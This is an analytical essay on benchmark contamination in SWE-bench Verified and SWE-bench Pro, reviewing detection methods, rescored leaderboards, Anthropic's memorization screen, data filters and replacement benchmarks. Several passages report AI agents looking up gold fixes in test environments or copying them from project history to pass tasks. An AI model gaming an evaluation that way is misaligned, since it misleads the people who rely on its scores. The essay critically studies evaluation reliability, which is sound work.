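Researchers can measure how much contamination inflates scores in small models that they train themselves. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that this requires training a separate model for each level of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six mathematics and science benchmarks. The contaminated version scored 53.27% on average, 10.8 points more than the clean one. The difference was about 18 points on the 2025 AIME problems but zero on another mathematics competition, AMC 2023, where both versions scored 77.5%.

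*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used a stricter design. Singh wrote 2,048 new tasks in Python and the database language SQL, each with four possible values. Nothing in the task indicates which value is correct, so a model that has not seen the answer should be right 25% of the time. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving one the answers to half of the tasks and the other the answers to the rest. Each task was therefore tested on a copy that had seen its answer and a copy that had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks canceled out.

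Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. These effects are small, given that each answer appeared dozens of times in training and memory could have raised accuracy by as much as 75 points. But their size partly reflects Singh's choice of settings, and the models only had to choose a value, not write a program. So the gain in either experiment can't simply be subtracted from a SWE-bench score, but the two experiments show that the same kind of exposure can add anything from nothing to many points.

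### How BenchChecker labels a task as contaminated

Outsiders can recalculate a commercial model's score without the tasks it was most likely exposed to, even though they cannot retrain the model. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

The first stage tests whether a repository was in the training data. Wu and colleagues give the model the beginning of a piece of code and collect many continuations. If one of them contains the exact word that comes next in the repository, they count a hit. They use code that repeats within the repository, and choose words that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from what comes before. They then calculate how likely it is that a model would get at least *k* hits from *n* prompts if it had never seen the repository:

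p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

P₀ is the chance of a hit on an unseen repository, estimated from repositories newer than the model's training cutoff. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the *n* prompts. With 20 prompts and a P₀ of 10%, five hits give a *p* of about 0.04, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but four hits give 0.13, which is above it. The full method also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

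The second stage checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. Model developers usually collect recent versions of repositories, so a fix that had survived until then was probably in the training data. Wu and colleagues look for code similar to every part of the gold patch. If the comparison is inconclusive, they put the later version of the code into the old, faulty program, run the task's tests, and label the task as contaminated if the tests pass.

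BenchChecker was tested on three open models, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, using The Stack v2, a public collection of code up to September 2023. The collection contains 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified's fixes. For StarCoder2, BenchChecker flagged 97.9% of the contaminated tasks and 9% of the clean ones. Four older methods, which use the probabilities a model assigns to each token, did little better than guessing.

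Wu and colleagues treat StarCoder, CodeGen2 and StarCoder2 as trained on The Stack v2, but the papers introducing the first two came out in May 2023, four months before the dataset's cutoff. So only StarCoder2 is a proper test against known training data. The validation also tests only whether a fix was in the data, not whether the model remembered it or needed it.

This limitation matters even more for commercial models. In the first stage, Wu and colleagues found all 12 of the benchmark's repositories in the training data of every closed model they examined, so that stage did not eliminate any tasks. The second stage does not prompt the model, and it would give the same labels to any two models with the same training cutoff, even if only one had memorized the fixes.

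### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wu and colleagues applied these labels to entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. For the ten best entries, the resolution rate on the remaining tasks was 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, than on the full set. On tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, it was 20% to 29% lower.

One of the ten is an agent from the software company EPAM that uses Claude Sonnet 4. It solved 384 of the 500 tasks, or 76.8%. BenchChecker flagged 326 tasks, and the agent solved 122 of the other 174, or 70.1%. That is a fall of 6.7 points, or 8.7% in relative terms. If the 174 tasks were clean and as hard as the full set, the 6.7 points would estimate how much the score was inflated.

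But the remaining tasks are harder:

| Estimated time for a developer | Solved, full set | Solved, remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 175 of 194 (90.2%) | 50 of 57 (87.7%) |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 194 of 261 (74.3%) | 66 of 91 (72.5%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 14 of 42 (33.3%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Tasks of one to four hours make up 8.4% of the full set but 14.4% of the remaining tasks. This is predictable, because the method flags a task on similarity only if every part of the fix has survived, and a long fix has more parts that developers might later rewrite.

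One can estimate the effect of the different mix by applying the agent's success rates on the full set to the remaining tasks:

(0.902 × 57 + 0.743 × 91 + 0.333 × 25 + 0.333 × 1) / 174 ≈ 73.4%

The change in difficulty therefore accounts for 3.4 of the 6.7 points, or about half. The other 3.3 points could be due to memory, differences in difficulty within each time range, or chance. In a random sample of 174 tasks with the same mix of difficulty, the agent would have solved 122 or fewer about one time in ten.

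The result for the hard tasks is even less certain. The agent's rate fell from 33.3% to 24.0%, a relative fall of 28%, but only 25 of the 42 tasks remain. One more success would have reduced the relative fall to 16%, and two more to 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the 24% rate is about 12% to 43%, which includes the original rate. If the 25 tasks had been chosen at random from the 42, the agent's rate on them would be 24% or lower about 11% of the time.

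All ten leading entries scored lower on the 42 remaining tasks, but these are not ten independent confirmations, because the entries all attempted the same tasks and seven used a Claude 4 model. If those tasks happen to be unusually difficult, all ten entries will do worse on them.

### Why the fall shrinks for newer models

Wu and colleagues also rescored the best entry for each of 15 models. The relative fall in score shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for Doubao-Seed, a 2025 model from ByteDance. They take this as a sign that newer models generalize better and depend less on memory.

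The trend is less clear when one measures the fall in points:

| Model | Full set | Remaining tasks | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 26.4% | 15.6 | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 6.7 | 8.7% |
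| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 4.1 | 5.2% |

GPT-4's score fell eight times as much as Doubao-Seed's in relative terms, but only about twice as much in points. The relative figure exaggerates the difference because GPT-4 started from a much lower score. The gap between two groups of tasks also tends to shrink as a model approaches 100% on both, whether or not it has memorized any of them.

The different mix of tasks explains only about 2.5 points of GPT-4's 9.5-point fall, and chance is unlikely to explain the rest. But the remaining tasks could be harder in ways that the time estimates miss.

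The comparison may also underestimate inflation in newer models, because they may remember many of the tasks that BenchChecker counts as "clean". BenchChecker treats a fix as absent from the training data if developers had rewritten it by the training cutoff. The number of "clean" tasks therefore rises from 132 for GPT-4 to 174 for Claude 4, even though a newer model has had more opportunities to see the fixes. If Django removed a piece of code in 2024, a model trained in 2025 could still have learned it from an older copy, the pull request page or the SWE-bench dataset. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss older versions and does not cover issue descriptions and discussions.

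Exposure to a fix does not guarantee success either. Wu and colleagues found 30 flagged tasks that all ten leading entries failed. In 16 of these, the models looked for the bug in the wrong place. In one, the fix changed a single line of a Django function that returns a time zone's name, but the model edited a function in Django's database code instead. Conversely, all ten entries solved 61 tasks that BenchChecker classified as clean, and the issue text contained hints about the solution in 21 of these.

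Wu and colleagues rescored only entries from before the release of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the rescoring doesn't include these models. For the strong models of 2025, the results are consistent with score inflation of several points, but also with little or no inflation.

### Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 13.1 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. To check whether memorization explained the improvement, Anthropic examined what the models wrote, which comes closer to measuring memory.

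A Claude model compared every patch with the reference solution and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model that wrote the patch had memorized the solution. The judge looked for signs such as identical code where other approaches were possible, or distinctive comments that matched. It was instructed to disregard similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged patches that copied a substantial part of the reference solution's comments.

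Anthropic removed a task for all the models if any attempt by any of them looked memorized, then recalculated the scores. It repeated this with cutoffs across the judge's whole range, because no single cutoff is clearly right. Claude Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.7, Anthropic removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks (Verified, Pro and a version in several programming languages), and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points.

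Anthropic says it saw signs of memorization in all three benchmarks. When it put the flagged tasks back, Claude Mythos Preview's score stayed roughly the same, while the two older models' scores fell. Anthropic says this is consistent with Claude Mythos Preview having memorized some difficult tasks that the older models could not solve, but it concludes that memorization does not explain the overall improvement.

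The check concerns the difference between two models' scores, not how much memory inflated each score. If Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had both gained five points from memory, their scores would be inflated but the difference between them would be accurate. Removing flagged tasks also does not show how many of them the model would have solved without memory, which might be all or none.

### What a detector with unknown errors can show

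The conclusion depends on how many memorized solutions the judge misses, and Anthropic does not report an error rate. *anthropic-error*, by kmdupr33, simulates this problem. The older model solves about 80% of 500 tasks, and every task gets a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. The newer model also solves about half of the tasks that the older one failed. The simulation raises the memorization scores of these newly solved tasks, so the whole improvement comes from tasks with raised scores.

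Working through these assumptions gives the following average results:

| Highest memorization score allowed | Older model | Newer model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 84.9% | 89.4% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 89.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 0.9 |

In the simulation, the newer model stays ahead at every cutoff, so a lead that survives the filter does not rule out memorization. The newer model's score also stays nearly level as flagged tasks are added back, while the older model's falls, much as Anthropic found. But the simulated lead shrinks by more than half at a cutoff of 0.7, and the lead Anthropic found shrank much less. The simulation does not show that memorization produced Anthropic's result.

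A less sensitive judge could produce numbers like Anthropic's. Suppose memory explained the entire 13.1-point lead on Verified, and that the judge caught 30% of those memorized solutions while wrongly flagging 10% of all other tasks. It would flag

0.3 × 13.1% + 0.1 × 86.9% ≈ 12.6%

of the benchmark. The lead on the remaining tasks would be

(0.7 × 13.1) / 0.874 ≈ 10.5 points

This narrows the lead by 2.6 points. Both results are within the ranges Anthropic reports for a cutoff of 0.7, even though the example assumes the whole lead came from memory. If the judge instead caught 90% of the memorized solutions and wrongly flagged 5% of other tasks, the lead would fall to about 1.6 points. Anthropic's result would then be strong evidence against memorization as the main explanation.

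Anthropic describes the 0.7 setting as "deliberately high-recall", meaning it should catch most memorized solutions, but gives no measurement of this. Testing many cutoffs helps somewhat, because a stricter cutoff also removes tasks that look only slightly suspicious. But it cannot help if memorized solutions score as low as original ones, which could easily happen on tasks with narrow tests. For example, a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` might write the rest of the code itself. Its patch would then pass because of memory but have little in common with the gold patch.

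Anthropic also reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when the tasks flagged by the judge were excluded. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, ddxgz objected that Anthropic published the full score without identifying those tasks. Publishing them would let others check the judge's decisions. Anthropic could also measure the judge's sensitivity by training a model on a known set of fixes and counting how many of the resulting patches the judge flags.

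### Evidence from private and altered benchmarks

Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos Preview improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. This is a good kind of evidence, but the system card's discussion of memorization does not give the benchmarks' names, sizes or scores, so readers cannot compare the private improvement with the public one. An improvement on private tasks would show that the model had become better at programming, but memorization could still have inflated its SWE-bench Verified score by a few points.

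One result in the same system card is easier to judge because the test, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, took place after Claude Mythos Preview's training cutoff. The model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. It had clearly improved a great deal at mathematics, but this result doesn't measure its ability to repair software.

*How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos a month or two ahead of the general trend on many high-quality benchmarks, but about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro. The larger lead is a small reason to suspect memorization, but the difference is uncertain, and Mythos could simply be especially good at programming.

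Anthropic used a more direct method on another benchmark, CharXiv, which tests whether models can read scientific charts. After confirming that most of the questions and answers were in its training data, it rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the new versions than on the originals, as did models from OpenAI and Google. This is good evidence that exposure to the CharXiv answers had little effect on the score.

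The system card reports no such test for SWE-bench, where changing the correct answer would mean changing both the program and its tests. The closest equivalent is Chen and colleagues' experiment with altered repositories. The losses they measured include the added difficulty of working in a less familiar codebase, so they don't measure how much the models gained from remembering fixes.

### The gap between Verified and SWE-bench Pro

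A much larger difference appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, where Anthropic reports 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 52.0% on SWE-bench Pro. It is tempting to attribute the missing 28.9 points to contamination, especially since OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for a contaminated benchmark. But the gap combines several effects:

gap = inflation on Verified − inflation on Pro + effect of harder or faulty tasks on Pro

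The gap between the two scores combines the effect of memory with the effects of other differences between the benchmarks. Anthropic calls SWE-bench Pro "substantially more difficult", and its tasks need larger changes across more files, so even a model with no memory of either benchmark would do worse on it. The broken tasks that OpenAI later found in Pro can raise or lower the score, because some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones.

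*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that Pro's public test environments contained later versions of the code, so agents could look up the fix with ordinary commands. Removing the later versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 6.87 points (from 57.45% to 50.58%) and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. Anthropic also saw signs of memorization on Pro. If leaks and memorization raise scores on Pro, the gap between Verified and Pro can understate the inflation on Verified.

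Later results confirm that the gap between Verified and Pro scores is a poor measure of contamination. The gap fell from 27.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 16.1 for Claude Mythos Preview, but the newer model did not necessarily remember less of Verified. It scored 13.1 points higher than Opus 4.6 on Verified, where it could have gained at most 19.2, and 24.4 points higher on Pro, where it had much more room to improve.

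## What follows for benchmarks built from public repositories

The answers to a benchmark made from merged pull requests were public before the benchmark existed. Model developers can try to keep those answers out of the training data, and benchmark makers can look for code or tasks that models are less likely to have seen. These defenses help, but none is complete, and some introduce new errors into the scores.

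### Filtering the training data

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes three filters for removing benchmark material from training data. One removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, which suits multiple-choice tests. Another compares every 20-token sequence in the training documents with those in the benchmarks, and removes any document with an overlap above 40%. A third removes documents that contain a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark makers put in their files for this purpose.

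Anthropic then searched the remaining data for fragments of the benchmarks and found low contamination for many of them. It gives no figure for SWE-bench.

These filters can find a copy of a benchmark, but they are poorly suited to finding a bug fix in ordinary code. Suppose a source file of 5,000 tokens contains a two-line fix, and the longest passage it shares with the gold patch is 80 tokens, including the unchanged lines around the fix. A text of *N* tokens contains *N* − 19 sequences of 20 tokens, so

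overlap = (80 − 19) / (5,000 − 19) ≈ 1.2%

Anthropic doesn't say whether it divides by the number of sequences in the document or in the benchmark item. If the whole task record has 900 tokens, dividing by its 881 sequences gives 6.9%, which is also far below 40%. Either way, the file stays in the training data. It also passes the question-and-answer filter because it contains no such pairs.

Very short files are an exception. The username fix is in a file of about 25 lines, and the gold patch shows 14 of them, so the filter might remove that file. But a diff puts a plus sign, a minus sign or a space before each line, which can prevent a match with the plain code. Anthropic found that differences in formatting had let some benchmark documents through.

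A stricter filter could search for the new lines alone. The login fix adds a check for a missing username or password. Many unrelated programs contain such a check, so this filter would remove a lot of harmless code. It would also remove the current version of Django's login module, which model developers want their models to know because their customers use Django. Keeping only the version from before the fix would teach the model outdated code.

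Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 with all three filters, but the model could still recite the old Astropy code word for word. That code was in ordinary source files, which the filters were not designed to remove.

### Why a canary string cannot mark the original code

A canary string works when the benchmark's makers control every copy of the answers. Anthropic gives the example of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work with such a string in its files. A developer can search for the string and remove whatever contains it, even without knowing what the benchmark looks like.

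SWE-bench can include a canary only in its own dataset. If the record for `django__django-11099` had one, a filter would remove that record but not the pull request page, later Django releases or Debian's copy of the file, because these didn't come from the dataset and wouldn't contain the canary.

Django's maintainers could add the string to their own repository, but Anthropic removes "collections of associated documents" along with a marked file, so its filter might discard all of Django. Older copies would still have no marker.

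A canary can at least help keep text that people produce because of the benchmark out of training data. Anthropic recommends adding canaries to models' answers as well as to benchmarks, because it found model-generated answers to AIME questions in its training data. In its February article, OpenAI also recommends password-protecting datasets. Anthropic says its web crawler does not access password-protected pages, so a password could keep the task records out of Anthropic's crawl, but the fix would still be public in the original repository.

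### SWE-bench Pro and the choice of repositories

Scale AI tried to reduce contamination in SWE-bench Pro by taking the public tasks from projects with strong copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The idea is that AI companies may avoid such code for legal reasons. Scale AI also obtained private code from companies.

According to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Anyone can download 731 of them. Scale AI keeps another 858 secret and publishes no results for them. The other 276 come from private code and have their own leaderboard.

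A license can discourage a company from training on code, but the public tasks come from projects whose code and pull requests anyone can still read on GitHub. The private code offers better protection because a web crawler can't reach it.

OpenAI's probe found contamination on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, but the cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious" than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This is encouraging, although Pro's patches are much longer and therefore harder to reproduce in full. If a model reproduced each token correctly 99% of the time, it would get a 100-token patch entirely right about 37% of the time. For a 1,500-token patch, the chance would be about 1 in 3.5 million. A model could therefore remember the important parts of many Pro fixes without reproducing any of them in full.

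Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the leader on both of Scale AI's boards in September 2026, with 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on the private ones. With this many tasks, a 10-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It could come from exposure to the public code, but private company code may also be harder to work with.

Even so, Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) that Pro has "no public ground-truth leakage". That claim is too strong for the 731 public tasks, because their fixes are online and Anthropic itself had found signs of memorization on Pro when it screened Claude Mythos Preview.

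### The faults that audits found in Pro

Criticism of SWE-bench Pro began the day after OpenAI recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so they don't check this. In another task, from a project called flipt, the operator "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of". The tests contained the same mistake, so a correct solution would fail.

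The audit also criticized the "requirements" that Scale AI adds to each task description. These specify details of the gold patch that the tests depend on, so that a model doesn't have to guess them. This is a sensible remedy for narrow tests, and it makes memorizing the fix less of an advantage because models that have never seen it get the same details. But the audit found that the requirements often revealed much more of the solution than the tests checked.

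In May 2026, the company Datacurve compared Pro with its own new benchmark, DeepSWE. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each and had 10 model configurations attempt every task three times, which comes to 900 attempts per benchmark. A judge model then assessed whether each patch really solved the problem:

| Error in the automatic grading | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
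|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 24% | 1.1% |

If these rates applied to every model, a model that truly solved a share *s* of Pro's tasks would score

measured score = 0.76 × s + 0.085 × (1 − s)

A model with a true rate of 60% would score 49%, and one with a true rate of 70% would score about 56%, so the tests would shrink a 10-point difference in ability to less than 7 points. A perfect model would score only 76%.

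Mythos 5 has scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, so the error rates cannot hold for all models. Thirty tasks may be too few to represent the benchmark, the judge may have been too lenient, or newer models may be better at working out what the tests check, including by looking up the fix. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to make Pro look worse than its own product, but OpenAI soon reached a similar conclusion.

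Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates OpenAI's retraction of its recommendation to 8 July 2026. In its audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to select 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them, a researcher made the final decision, and OpenAI labeled 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) as broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

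The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the book catalog OpenLibrary. The task description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI attributes many of these faults to the source of the tasks. Programmers write issues and pull requests for each other, often with a long discussion in between, and they write tests to check one particular change. A program that collects this material cannot easily turn it into fair benchmark tasks. Using code under a different license does not fix this, so a benchmark can have less contamination than SWE-bench Verified and still be a worse test.

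### Using tasks newer than the model

Live benchmarks such as SWE-rebench keep adding tasks that models haven't trained on, but later models may train on those tasks. A pull request from February 2026 can't be in the training data of a model whose data ends in January, but it may be in the next version's. To compare old and new models fairly, evaluators have to keep running both on new tasks.

Small monthly sets also make it hard to distinguish between models of similar ability. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks, exactly one of them succeeds on a share *d* of the tasks, and their scores differ by *g*. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the number of tasks must be about

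n ≈ 4d / g²

With *d* at 20% and *g* at 3 points, this is 4 × 0.20 / 0.03², or about 890 tasks. SWE-rebench's February set had 57, so collecting enough at that rate would take almost 16 months. By then, new models might have trained on the earliest tasks.

Renewing a benchmark with careful human review would take a lot of work. With three reviewers per task and SWE-bench Verified's 68.3% rejection rate, producing 57 tasks a month would require about 180 candidates and 540 reviews each month. Automatic collection avoids this work but lets in more unfair tests.

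Benchmarks in some subjects are easier to renew. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic uses ArXivMath, which takes questions with a definite answer from the abstracts of new mathematics papers each month. Anthropic chose the March and April 2026 sets, 71 problems in total, to avoid overlap with the training data. A new coding task also needs a working version of the software, as well as tests that recognize different correct solutions.

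OpenAI used newer tasks to check a security benchmark when it released OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of June to August 2026:

| Model | ExploitBench | New flaws, June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
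| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

These drops don't measure memorization, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But the new set is better for comparing the models. GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score on the old set, which hid how much room for improvement remained.

### SWE Atlas and the similarity check

Another option is to keep the public code but change the tasks. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains 284 new tasks that software engineers wrote for 18 active open-source repositories. The model has to answer questions about how a program works in 124 of them, write new tests in 90, and refactor code in 70, which means reorganizing it without changing what it does.

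The new wording means that a model cannot connect a familiar issue text with its fix. However, the refactoring tasks come from real merged pull requests, so their gold patches are as public as those of SWE-bench Verified. To look for memorization, Raghavendra and colleagues compared successful patches with the gold patches. Their main measure is the Jaccard similarity of the added lines:

J = lines in both patches / lines in either patch

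For refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that successful patches shared "roughly a third to half" of their added lines with the gold patch and that the models wrote the rest independently.

The actual share is probably higher. If two patches each add 100 lines and have 67 in common, they contain 133 distinct lines in total, and their similarity is 67/133, or about 0.50. For patches of equal length, a similarity of 0.51 means that about two-thirds of the lines match, and 0.35 means that about half do.

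That much agreement still doesn't prove memorization, because refactoring often moves existing lines to a new place, and any good solution would contain many of them. Also, 64% of the refactoring tasks specify the interface the new code must have. On the test-writing tasks, where models have more freedom, the average similarity was only 0.08 to 0.11.

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that a model reciting gold patches would produce many similarities close to 1. But they publish only averages, and an average of 0.51 could include many near-perfect copies. Like Anthropic's screen, a similarity check can also miss a patch in which the model remembered only one important name. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not rule out contamination.

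They also checked whether models looked up solutions, because their setup needed internet access. They found searches of GitHub's raw files in only 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed.

The grading in SWE Atlas may do more to limit the effect of memory. In addition to automatic tests, it uses a judge model to check each solution against requirements written by experts. In one example from the instructions, a requirement suggests moving code into a shared package and names a possible location, but the judge must accept other locations too. A model therefore gains nothing from remembering which location the developers chose, whereas under a narrow test that could decide whether it passed.

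This solution depends on the judge's accuracy. Raghavendra and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, and it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on 200 human gradings. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge is therefore fairly reliable, but it adds a source of error that a benchmark based only on tests does not have.

### Writing tasks from scratch

The surest way to keep answers out of training data is not to publish them. Datacurve took this approach with DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Hand-written tests check what the program does instead of requiring a particular implementation, and the agents have no internet access.

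A model may still know the repositories, but the tasks are spread across enough of them to limit this advantage. The median is one task per repository, according to AI Engineer's (2026) description of a talk by James Shi of Datacurve.

Custom tasks are expensive, so benchmarks that use them tend to be small. In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, four models score between 72.7% and 74.1% on DeepSWE. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than two tasks out of 113, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank these models.

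OpenAI goes further in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. Experts in each field write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge the results as a whole. OpenAI calls this "resource-intensive" but gives no cost. SWE Atlas gives some idea of the work involved. A team separate from the writers reviewed the tasks and reference solutions, and then three experts audited each task, for a total of 852 audits across 284 tasks.

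Keeping tasks private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The LessWrong audit of Pro was possible because anyone could download the tasks, and OpenAI's audit used the same public set. The share of broken tasks among the 858 secret ones is unknown. When a company reports progress on its own private benchmark, readers have to trust both its tasks and its grading. For example, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9% on internal database tasks, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't check whether those tests are fair.

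Secret tasks can also become exposed over time. Testing a commercial model normally requires sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the developer must agree not to train on them. An independent organization could keep the tasks and publish some after each round so that outsiders could inspect them, but it would then have to pay for replacements.

### What developers and evaluators did after February 2026

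OpenAI kept to its decision. A table in R&D World (2026) has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's coding results for GPT-6 Astra include DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode and OpenAI's internal tasks, but neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro.

Anthropic continued to report both benchmarks. The scores below come from its Opus 4.8 system card and from R&D World:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
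|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 58.6% |

Raghavendra and colleagues write that Anthropic left the tasks flagged by its memorization screen out of Opus 4.7's headline scores, but ddxgz points out that the model's 64.3% score on SWE-bench Pro includes them. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic refers readers to the screening it did for Claude Mythos Preview and gives no new results. This is weaker evidence than screening Opus 4.8 itself, because a screen of one model cannot show how much a later model has memorized.

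Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but keeps its results available. It upgraded its testing software in February 2026 and re-evaluated important models on the 484 tasks that run reliably on its computers.

Pro also lost support. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' history. The switch raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, although neither product had changed. Pro scores still appear in developers' own results, and in September Morph found one of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of them.

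OpenAI named no replacement when it withdrew its support for Pro. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* suggests three candidates: DeepSWE, ProgramBench and ITBench-AA, which tests how well agents diagnose faults in computer infrastructure.

Memorization could easily become a problem again with ProgramBench. As Anthropic describes it, a model receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way, without internet access or tools for recovering the source code. The tests examine only the program's behavior, so the model doesn't have to guess function names. But the 200 programs include SQLite, a widely used database, and ripgrep, a search tool, and the source code for both is public. Remembering that code could help a model much more than remembering a two-line fix.

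### Keeping or dropping an imperfect benchmark

The best reason to keep SWE-bench Verified is that people know its faults. Outsiders can inspect every task, remove the bad ones and recalculate old scores. The benchmark also has results going back to 2024, which a replacement lacks. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months, so switching quickly can replace known errors with undiscovered ones.

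The strongest models, however, have almost no room left to improve on the benchmark. Mythos 5's score of 95.5% leaves about 22 tasks unsolved, and it leads Fable 5 by two or three tasks. Given how many tasks have faulty tests, memory of a few function names could easily decide which model ranks higher. A higher score at this level is very weak evidence that a model is better at programming.

The benchmark remains more useful for evaluating smaller models, which still fail many of its tasks, and for comparing two scaffolds that run the same model. Memorization can distort both uses, but in the second, both scaffolds run a model that has memorized the same fixes. Researchers who study contamination also need a benchmark with public answers.

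The choice is harder because companies also use coding scores in safety decisions. Anthropic, for example, used a difficult subset of SWE-bench Verified to help test whether Claude Opus 4.5 could work autonomously. If memorization inflates that score, a company may overestimate a model and add unnecessary precautions. Tests that reject correct solutions are more dangerous because they can make a capable model look safe. Removing only the memorized tasks would fix the inflated scores but not the wrongly rejected solutions.

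A developer that still reports scores on the benchmark could make them much more useful by publishing the result of every attempt on every task. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores without tasks later found to be faulty, and without rerunning the model.
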